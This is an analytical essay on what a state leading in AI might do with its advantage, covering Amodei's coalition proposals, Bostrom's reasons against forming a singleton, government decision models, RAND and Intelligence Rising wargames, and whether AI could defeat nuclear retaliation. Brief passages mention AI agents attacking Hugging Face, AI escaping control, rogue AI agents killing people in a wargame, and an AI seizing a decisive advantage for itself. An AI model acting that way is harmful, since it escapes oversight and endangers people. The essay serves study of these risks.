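Voters might restrain a leader out of self-interest even if they had no moral objection. Delaney points out that the American public does not care much about gaining a decisive advantage, but would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. A government that still answered to voters would therefore prefer a settlement, particularly if it could get most of what it wanted while both countries survived as major powers. But hawks might win the argument by presenting compromise as weakness. Voters also can't object to an operation they have not heard of, so they are much more likely to prevent an invasion than a secret cyberattack. They would have hardly any influence if the first mover were an autocracy.

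### Using the lead to bargain

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a middle course in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente", and it works roughly as follows:

1. A coalition of democracies gets ahead in AI by building quickly, securing its supply of chips and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries.
2. It uses AI to gain military superiority.
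3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries, in return for their support.
4. Its adversaries become isolated, and eventually find that they are better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme in which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. The plan combines Ikenberry's and Aschenbrenner's bargains. Two months later, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, similarly urged the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI.

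By mid-2026, Amodei had dropped the name and added details. *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that coalition members share chips, defend one another and speed up approval of new medicines. They would have to reject AI-powered repression, but would keep full authority over their own affairs. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, and until then he wants the coalition to make it "less and less attractive" to stay out. He thinks a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

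Amodei's essays of autumn 2026 changed his position on slowing AI development more than his position on China. In January he had argued that slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By September, he had changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building new AI and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and that democracies then agree to limit the pace of progress and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can. This would give China a role in AI safety without requiring it to join the coalition first.

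Amodei still wanted the United States to keep its lead, but to use it to make AI safer. According to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State*, Amodei's essay says that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If American companies are eight months ahead, they can slow down by up to eight months to work on safety, and a larger lead would let them be more careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, welcomes a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents. It still asks Washington to maintain export controls, and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic also says that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

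The entente is much milder than conquest, but a country may not feel free to refuse an offer from someone strong enough to destroy it. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry similarly called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. The complaint is partly self-serving, since China would like the chips, but it accurately describes the plan.

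*Current Affairs*, an American political magazine, objects that Amodei overlooks the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and set off an arms race. It calls his worldview "shockingly simplistic", with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other. The dilemma is especially severe here because membership would require giving up AI-powered repression. If the Communist Party regards surveillance and censorship as essential to its survival, it may see this as a demand to give up power. In Patell and Guest's terms, an offer that Amodei intends as restraint could look like trampling to the government receiving it.

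China could also say no. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy points out that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on anything Moscow cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation. Amodei proposes containing and outcompeting a government that stays out. A nuclear-armed rival would then see the coalition pull further ahead, and Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

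## The case that a government would struggle to choose

The arguments for attacking and for holding back both assume that the leading country decides like one person weighing the options. A real government may fail to agree on anything before the lead is gone, or may settle on something that hardly any of its members wanted.

### Why people might not use a decisive advantage

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a "singleton", a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. A world government, a conquering state or an AI could be a singleton. Bostrom gives five reasons why a human organisation might not try to create one, but thinks these reasons would apply much less to an AI acting for itself.

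One reason is that people's aims are limited, so each extra unit of wealth or land matters less to them than the one before. Few would bet all their savings on a coin toss that might double them, and Bostrom thinks a state would not risk its whole territory for a 10% chance of becoming ten times as large. If a state values resources by their square root, for example, four times the land is worth only twice as much to it. It would then need a better than 71% chance of success before it staked everything on doubling in size. An AI that valued every extra unit equally would take the same bet at anything above 50%. A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter, suggested that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it would probably have refused even odds of world hegemony or destruction, but an AI that did not mind risk might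 have accepted them.

People also make many decisions without maximising anything. Some stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. Some refuse to do certain things, such as killing civilians, whatever the benefit. Others do what they think a general or a president is supposed to do. A government with a booming economy and peaceful borders might never look for a way to dominate the world, because nothing it wants seems to require one.

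Bostrom's third reason is confusion. Revolutions often disappoint the people who made them, even when they succeed, so people hesitate before doing something irreversible that breaks accepted norms and has no precedent. A superintelligence might see the consequences more clearly and hesitate less.

Fourth, the members of a winning group have to worry about each other. Bostrom imagines 100 people who could seize power. Sixty of them could shut out the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could shut out the other 25, and 20 of the 35 could shut out the other 15. Anyone in the original 100 might end up a victim, so they all have some reason to defend the existing rules. An AI that is a single agent does not have this problem. The argument fits a coup, or a company plotting to take over the world, better than it fits an elected government that hacks a foreign data centre. Officials who order such an attack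 don't normally put their own rights at risk. They might worry more about weapons that could also be used to control people at home.

The last reason is the death and expense that conquest would bring. Bostrom thinks that conquering the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s would have taken an almost unthinkable toll in lives and money. But he expects that a first strike would be much more tempting to a country so advanced that it could disarm all others at the press of a button without hurting anyone.

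Bostrom thinks a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage is more likely to use that advantage than the historical record might suggest. A government that uses a superintelligence would lose some of the inhibitions on his list. Its AI could reduce confusion, lower the costs, and replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders or plot against each other. KatjaGrace's summary of the chapter mentions "AI solutions to loyalty issues" among the things that could widen a leader's advantage. The remaining inhibitions are mostly the leaders' own limited aims, scruples and sense of what their job allows. Limited aims, like the costs of war, restrain greed better than they restrain fear.

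### The same lead in three kinds of government

*Essence of Decision* (1971), by the political scientist Graham Allison, is the best-known account of why governments do not behave like single minds. It explains the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 three times, each with a different model. All three models apply to the opening case, in which a company's AI gives its country a lead of perhaps a year.

In the rational actor model, a government has goals, compares its options and picks the best one. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade of Cuba because it showed resolve without killing anyone and left the next move to the Soviet Union. A government leading in AI that decided this way would make the sort of calculation set out earlier. If it feared its main rival but could not rule out nuclear retaliation, it might reject war, quietly sabotage the rival's data centres and use the year to build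 missile defences.

Allison's second model treats a government as a loose collection of organisations, each with its own routines. Leaders mostly choose among the things these organisations already know how to do. In Cuba, for example, Soviet crews laid out their missile sites much as they did at home and at first hardly camouflaged them, which helped American analysts recognise them. No ministry has a routine for using a one-year lead in AI. The export-control office would propose a longer list of banned chips, the cyber command would propose more of the operations it already runs, and the defence ministry would start negotiating a contract with the company. Each step is sensible, but the year would be over by the time they were finished, and the lead would have gone unused without anyone deciding against using it.

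Routines can also push a government towards violence. If the armed forces have a detailed plan for a strike and nobody has a plan for a deal, a president who asks for options at short notice will be offered the strike.

In the third model, decisions result from bargaining between officials whose views depend partly on their jobs. In 1962, the US military chiefs pressed for air strikes and an invasion, while defence secretary Robert McNamara argued for a blockade. In the AI case, the defence secretary might want to disable the rival's data centres, while the secretary of state wants an agreement and the treasury secretary worries about a market crash. The company's chief executive, whose engineers are the only people who can run the system, objects to using it as a weapon. They compromise on a small cyberattack and an invitation to talks, a combination none of them would have chosen alone.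 The rival discovers the attack and refuses to talk.

So the same lead could produce deliberate sabotage, a wasted year or a botched half-measure, depending on how the government works. Stephen Krasner objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that such accounts give presidents too little credit and blame. A president appoints the senior officials, decides whose advice to hear and can overrule them. Krasner's objection is strongest in a crisis that has the president's full attention, as an AI lead would if the president believed in it, and much weaker in the months before, while officials are still arguing about whether the company's claims are true. Laws and chains of command also affect how far a president can act alone.

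An autocrat has fewer people to persuade, but Allison's models still apply to autocracies such as the Soviet Union, which built its missile sites in Cuba carelessly. An autocrat may also hear less bad news because subordinates are afraid to deliver it.

### Too many options

A government could struggle even if everyone in it wanted the same thing. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, both of RAND, had set out five problems that such a system might cause:

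1. It might suddenly provide a "wonder weapon", such as the ability to break an enemy's cyber defences so thoroughly that the first strike settles the matter.
2. It might gradually shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it, for example by favouring those who search for hidden weapons over those who hide them.
3. It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
4. It might escape control and act in the world on its own account.
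5. The race to build it might cause instability, or even a war, before anyone has it.

A government would face all five at once, and what helps with one can make another worse. Rushing to find the wonder weapon before a rival does would intensify the race. Giving the armed forces quick access to a new system leaves less time to find out whether anyone can control it. Slowing down to check might let the rival get the weapon first.

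A lead in AI is also a lead in whatever the AI can invent, so there is no fixed list of options. If advisers propose ten measures and the government can accept or reject each one, there are 1,024 possible packages, even before considering targets or timing. Most would be silly, but someone has to rule them out, and the list may be out of date a month later because the system has designed something new.

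Nobody will have used most of these capabilities before. A team can test a cyberweapon on a copy of a rival's network, but the copy may be inaccurate, and a test on the real network could reveal the weapon. Nobody could fully rehearse a disarming strike. Even if the strike worked, officials would have to guess how allies, markets and other nuclear powers would respond.

Waiting can then be the right choice even for Allison's rational actor. Suppose a weapon is, as far as anyone knows, equally likely to be a good one that works 95% of the time or a bad one that works half the time. Success gains 10 points and failure loses 40. Using the weapon now has an expected value of −3.75, so the government should not do so. If it could first find out which kind it has, it would use only the good one, and the expected value would rise to 3.75. Even with a 40% chance that the lead disappears during testing,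 waiting still has an expected value of 2.25. A sensible government would therefore wait, though this would look like paralysis from outside and four times in ten it would lose its lead before testing finished.

Leaders might also fail to recognise the lead, as Rendall and colleagues warn. Bostrom thought intelligence agencies might miss an approaching breakthrough, or politicians might ignore a correct warning. He pointed out that the physicist Leó Szilárd had to go through Eugene Wigner to reach Albert Einstein, who then signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. In 2014, Bostrom saw little sign that the agencies were looking for promising AI projects. Governments now test the leading models themselves, so they are much less likely to be completely unaware of a breakthrough. But officials could still disagree for months about what a new system's test results mean.

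### Whether AI advisers would make it easier

However, a government with the world's best AI could ask it what to do. The system could forecast how rivals would respond, simulate the crisis thousands of times and reduce the 1,024 packages to three. It could read every intelligence report, which no president can. If it had already made good predictions about troop movements, oil prices or other things officials could check, they would have some reason to trust it on harder questions.

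But officials would have no past cases against which to check the most important predictions, such as how a nuclear power would react to a rival gaining a decisive lead in AI. They would also struggle to tell a brilliant recommendation from a confidently stated mistake. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, on AI and deterrence, mentions the concern that defence planners could come to rely on brittle AI recommendations whose reasoning they cannot inspect. The AI advising officials might also be the system whose use they are debating, and the company that built it would have an interest in the outcome.

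Governments can prepare for this. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend a larger pool of AI experts in government, and Mitre wants officials to experiment with the technology and plan for surprises. People who have used a system for two years should be better at spotting its bad advice than people who started using it last week.

Expert advice would not settle disagreements about aims. If an AI estimated that a cyberattack carried a 3% risk of nuclear war, the defence secretary could still think this acceptable and the secretary of state could think it insane. Each department might also have its own AI and use it to argue more effectively for what it already wanted.

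AI could also help a president get around the disagreement. A leader who now needs hundreds of officials to plan and carry out an operation might need only a few if AI did most of the work. The government would then act more like the single decision-maker in the rational actor model, and some of the obstacles to an attack would disappear. AI advice would probably reduce confusion and delay, but a divided cabinet would still be an obstacle unless someone had the power to ignore it.

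### What happened when officials played it out

RAND's Day After AGI exercises come fairly close to the opening case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials on the US National Security Council who advise the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In the first turn, the players read reports about a crisis and discuss what to recommend. In the second, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts later identify the judgements it depended on.

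Girven, one of the RAND researchers who run the series, has counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of such simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest published set, ten exercises with 119 participants, but these were about a pandemic caused by an escaped AI-designed virus, not a lead over rivals.

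The most relevant scenario is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. US intelligence first reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that the players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. The players wanted a way to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

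The players' recommendations depended heavily on whether they believed in a first-mover advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal processes. They also took more seriously options that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

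This supports the view that a government would be divided, since players with the same briefing wanted nearly opposite things. The division might end if those who believe the chance to act is brief persuade the president, and that belief would also give them a reason to skip procedures that would otherwise slow them down. But the belief may only partly explain why they want to confront China, because people who already want a confrontation may find it easier to believe in a first-mover advantage. The players were also discussing how to avoid falling behind, which is a different decision from whether to attack while ahead.

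Smith and colleagues report on four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading around the world.

In the first turn, the players could not choose a response without knowing who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. In such a case, a compromise between officials, as in Allison's third model, could be worse than either side's plan. The players looked instead for steps that made sense whoever was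 responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

But the players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. Bostrom expects confusion to make people hesitate before an irreversible step. That seems right when doing nothing feels safe, but confusion may have the opposite effect when people think they are already under attack.

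Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, including seven who had been or still were top-level decision-makers. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. RAND Europe has since used the format with more senior groups. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

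### Slow governments that still attack

Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers in Britain and the United States, follows the race for much longer. It usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects without knowing what the others are doing, and it can keep some of its choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024.

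Governments in these games were usually slow, reacting to problems AI had already caused. Some players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale. US teams spent much of their time on elections, and a change of party could wreck the previous president's agreements. When they tried to nationalise a company, they had to get past Congress or the courts. More often they settled for a partnership in which the company kept the final decision on whether to release its most advanced AI. Players on the Chinese government team and its technology company tended to sit together and act as one, without anyone telling them to.

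In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader, often by hacking, to stop it from getting the most advanced AI. Some games ended in military conflict, and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. A government that took years to regulate AI could still choose violence in the last turn, when it seemed that it would otherwise lose permanently. The companies were equally decisive about racing. In almost every game, the facilitators offered the choice of delaying release because of immediate safety concerns, and no team took it.

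There is less evidence that a leader would use a decisive advantage, partly because leaders in the games rarely had one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that occasionally a team gained one through cyber power and the game ended early. Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn.

The rules explain part of these results. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. They also limited each team to two policy actions a turn and added dice rolls for US elections, so it is not very surprising that governments were slow. The attacks are more informative because players came up with them on their own, although the conditions for winning encouraged rivalry. Three people who helped design the game also ran it, decided what players' actions achieved and drew the lessons. They had filled in their standard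 record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

Many of the players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and most were from the United States or Europe. They portrayed China as more predictable than the United States and at least as careful about safety. This portrayal reflects how such people imagine Chinese leaders and is poor evidence about the leaders themselves. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

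### How far to trust role-play

People in a game know that nobody will die and that it will soon be over. They don't have to answer to voters, and two hours is too short for the leaks, resignations and exhaustion of a real crisis. These differences could make them more reckless than real officials, or more restrained, since they risk nothing by acting on principle. Reid Pauly found in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) that officials and experts in Cold War wargames were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. That matches what real leaders did and suggests that experienced players keep at least some of their real inhibitions in a game.

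RAND does not present its exercises as forecasts. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and Smith and colleagues use games to explore problems whose parts nobody yet understands. The number of groups that chose to attack is therefore weak evidence of how likely a real government would be to attack. The games are better at showing which beliefs players disagree about, what information they ask for first and which plans they cannot carry out together.

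A more direct test would give all the players a large lead and randomly vary what they are told about it. Some groups would learn that the lead will vanish within a year, and others that it is permanent. Some would learn that the rival can still retaliate, and others that it cannot. If the groups with a vanishing lead bypassed normal procedures more often, that would be much better evidence that believing a lead will soon end causes governments to act.

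## Whether AI could remove a rival's power to retaliate

Before using an AI lead against a nuclear-armed rival, a government would need to know whether the rival could still hit back. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy points out that the United States has limited leverage over Russia. The same is true even of North Korea, although the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic strength. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side usually won, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if its army is losing.

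AI could make the leader much stronger militarily and still leave it vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, describes three ways the leader could remove that threat. It could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between the rival's leaders and its forces, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. AI might also invent a method that nobody has thought of.

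### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker already knows where a rival's missile silos are. Submarines at sea are the hardest targets, because seawater blocks radar and other noise in the ocean masks their sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining many faint signals. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and its movement leaves a wake that radar satellites can sometimes detect. The policy researcher Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also lists satellites that fire laser pulses into the water, and underwater drones that follow a submarine once something else has found it. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that combining new technologies could allow constant tracking of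 submarines, mobile launchers and bombers.

Each method of finding submarines has physical limits. Lasers reach submarines only within about 200 metres of the surface and do not work through cloud. Neither lasers nor radar can find anything under sea ice. A submarine that goes deeper and slower leaves a weaker wake. Magnetic signals fall with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts the signal to an eighth. Pimpale expects that an attacker would need to combine several kinds of sensor.

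A country can also protect its submarines cheaply by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home, though these are often shallow, which makes wakes easier to spot. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the great powers could move them into Lakes Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow.

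The United States came fairly close to solving the problem of tracking missile submarines during the Cold War. It laid underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines had to pass on their way to the Atlantic, and then sent its own submarines and aircraft to follow them. A US Pacific Fleet commander from the mid-1980s later said that his staff could do a "body count" of the Soviet missile submarines. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was very good at tracking them for a while, but says it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

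Mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying missiles, look easier to find. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at sorting through such data, so it could greatly shrink the area that an attacker would have to bombard. But the launchers' owner can hide them in tunnels, put netting over roads, build decoys or drive the trucks faster. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that AI could help a country hide its weapons as much as it helps an attacker find them, for instance by steering underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine or by inserting fake images into a satellite feed.

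### Cutting off the order to fire

An attacker might not have to find every weapon if it could stop launch orders from reaching the crews. The US nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI could help an attacker hack or jam these systems, or target the satellites.

The hacking results of 2026 make it more plausible that AI could remove a rival's power to retaliate. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to discover software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform of a real company, Hugging Face. Pimpale still thinks AI is unlikely to take over a launch-warning system outright, but expects it to confuse or delay the people who rely on one.

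Success in hacking a test network is weak evidence that an attack on a nuclear command network would succeed. A hacker in a test can usually learn from a failed attempt and try again. An attack on a nuclear command network would have to work the first time, at a chosen minute, against several backup systems that use different software. The attacker could practise only on an imperfect copy, because a test on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

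Nuclear-armed states also isolate many of these systems from the internet, so someone or something has to carry an attack inside. The Stuxnet virus reached isolated computers in Iran's nuclear programme this way, and an AI might help by finding a disgruntled contractor. It would still have to overcome parts of the system that have no software. British submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing launch authority to others if the leadership is dead. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them.

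Hacking would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons during the delay. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach any inland target in about ten minutes, while leaders might need 15 minutes or more to assess the warning and order a response. A few minutes of confusion could therefore determine whether silo-based missiles were launched in time, but would matter much less for a submarine that could wait a week before firing.

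### Shooting down what is left

A missile defence has less than half an hour to detect a launch, follow warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them. AI could predict their paths better, help tell real warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors. Winter-Levy doubts this would be enough, because decoys cost less than interceptors and rivals can disguise their missile tests to mislead any AI trained on the test data.

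Today's American missile defense system is small. According to Pimpale, it has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each incoming warhead would give about a 96% chance of stopping that warhead, but the system could then engage only 11 warheads. Even if the rival used no decoys, the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%.

Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But the interceptors would keep circling the Earth, so at any moment most would be too far away to reach the missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on AI and deterrence, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. A rival could also launch many missiles from one small area and overwhelm the interceptors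 overhead.

Even a perfect missile defense would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leading country's cities in advance, perhaps along the same routes as illegal drugs. Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. But a hidden nuclear bomb would be far more dangerous to move and guard, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent.

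### Why Fearon expects retaliation to survive

Fearon asks what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. He does not claim to know what one could invent, and he says that if people may imagine any ability that physics allows, they can always describe a threat that nothing could counter. His argument has three main parts.

A disarming strike would require thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people to work as intended within minutes. Replacing the people with machines would remove some sources of error and add others.

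Nobody could run a realistic test of whether AI can remove a rival's power to retaliate. An AI could run a million simulations, but people or machines would have to build them from incomplete information about the rival. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a journal article on AI in nuclear forces, warns that people often trust a new technology too much before they have learned how it fails.

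The defender has cheap countermeasures, many of which need no advanced AI. It can build decoys, isolate its computers, hide weapons in new places and make some decisions at random. If a general chooses a launcher's next hiding place by tossing a coin in a closed room, no AI, however intelligent, can work out the choice before the general gives the order.

Fearon concedes that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and that states might respond with a costly and dangerous arms race. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people in charge of the weapons, though he says everyone might then have bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

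Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion but put more weight on speed. They think the outcome depends on whether AI produces new military abilities faster than rivals can adapt. Rivals would have time to respond if AI progress took years, especially if they could see the leader filling the ocean with sensors. If it took weeks, the leader might for a time be able to find weapons the rival believed it had hidden. Better analysis of data the leader already collects would be particularly dangerous, because the rival might not notice any change.

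Even then, the leading country would have to trust its own AI. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty. The president would have to believe that the AI had identified every decoy, and then fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

The lack of a realistic test seems the hardest of Fearon's three points to overcome. The leading state could learn something by practising finding its own submarines and hacking a copy of its own command network, but not how well the same methods would work against a rival's secret countermeasures. The argument from cheap countermeasures is weaker, because a state has to know that it needs them and have time to put them in place.

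### Why a large gap might be different

Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been impractical mostly because of their cost. An attacker has to prevent launches before its weapons arrive, find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept any missiles that survive and overcome the political taboo against nuclear use. None of this is physically impossible. If AI did most of the design, engineering and paperwork, the country leading in AI might be able to afford all of it by the mid-2030s, even without superintelligence.

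The argument depends on what each side must spend to offset the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, the leader must spend ten times as much as its rival to keep up. But if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival would spend ten times as much on each new missile as the leader spent to stop it.

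That example requires a hundredfold fall in interceptor prices, but Pimpale predicts that AI could cut military hardware costs about tenfold. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. That might be enough for a leader much richer than its rival, but not if each missile carried several warheads and a dozen decoys.

Pimpale has some evidence that large savings are possible. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and administration account for about half to two-thirds of spending, and much of that is desk work. But even if AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still have a third to a half of their present costs. A tenfold reduction in total costs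 would also require cutting production costs by roughly 70 to 80%. Production costs include engineers and purchased parts, which AI could make cheaper, so cuts of that size are possible, but the companies' accounts do not show that they will happen.

Pimpale's case is strongest for a surprise attack in peacetime, whereas Fearon mostly considers a rival that has prepared its forces well. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and many of their submarines in port. The attacker would know where nearly everything was, except for a handful of submarines at sea. It could strike the known targets with missiles from nearby submarines, hunt for the rest and use its defences against whatever it missed.

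A rival that became suspicious could send out its trucks and submarines within days, which would make the attack much harder. More lasting responses would take longer. Pimpale thinks a state with a sufficient AI lead could be ready to strike in two to five years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years, even with extremely advanced AI. The leader could also keep adjusting its plans faster than a less capable rival could respond.

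However, the attacker would have to hide months of preparation by several branches of its armed forces, including an unusual number of submarines near the rival's coast. Pimpale calls this coordination by far the biggest uncertainty in degrading a rival's ability to launch on warning. AI also cannot speed up every part of the work. Engineers still have to build and launch satellites, and even after AI has done all the thinking, experiments and manufacturing limit how fast the project can go.

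In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at today's pace. The United States is building 12 Columbia-class missile submarines to serve for decades. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years beyond what planners expected by the end of that submarine's life.

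One possible route is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which could make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. AI shows some promise in the search for such materials, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. The tenfold figure is also an assumption. Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. Since they wrote that in February, AI has made striking progress in mathematics, but proving a theorem doesn't require the prototype, ship and six months of sea trials that a new detector would.

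Faster research would help the defender too, if it had comparable AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore treats nuclear weapons as a way to buy time, which helps only a state that can use it to improve its own AI and forces. On that view, the United States probably could not disarm China, which has a strong AI industry. Russia has a larger arsenal but hardly any AI industry, so its position could get steadily worse, and smaller nuclear powers would be in the most danger. Comparing rivals by their AI capacity seems more useful than asking whether nuclear deterrence survives in general. The leading state might also become able to disarm some nuclear states long before it could safely attack its main rival.

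### How good the attack would have to be

Suppose a rival has 300 separate nuclear targets, such as silos, trucks and submarines, and the attacks on them succeed or fail independently. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each target, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the chance for each target is 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all is about 74%. The frightened leader in the earlier calculation would accept at most a 12% risk of retaliation, which, without missile defence, would require a success rate of about 99.96% per target.

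Failures would be correlated, since one software error could affect every missile, or one kind of decoy could fool every sensor. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the plan works as expected, with 99.9% success against each target, and a 10% chance that the rival has found a way to lower this to 90%. The average success rate per target is then 98.9%. If failures were independent, that average would give a 4% chance of destroying every target, but because they are correlated, the chance is about 67%.

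So shared failures can make a perfect strike more likely than the simple calculation suggests, but they also make the bad outcomes much worse. If the rival has found the trick, about 30 targets survive, and one of them might be a submarine with dozens of warheads or more. Better missiles would not help much, because the attacker's chance of complete success could not exceed about 90% until it discovered and defeated the trick. An attacker that did not know about the trick would put its chance at 74% and would not know that it was also risking a disaster on that scale.

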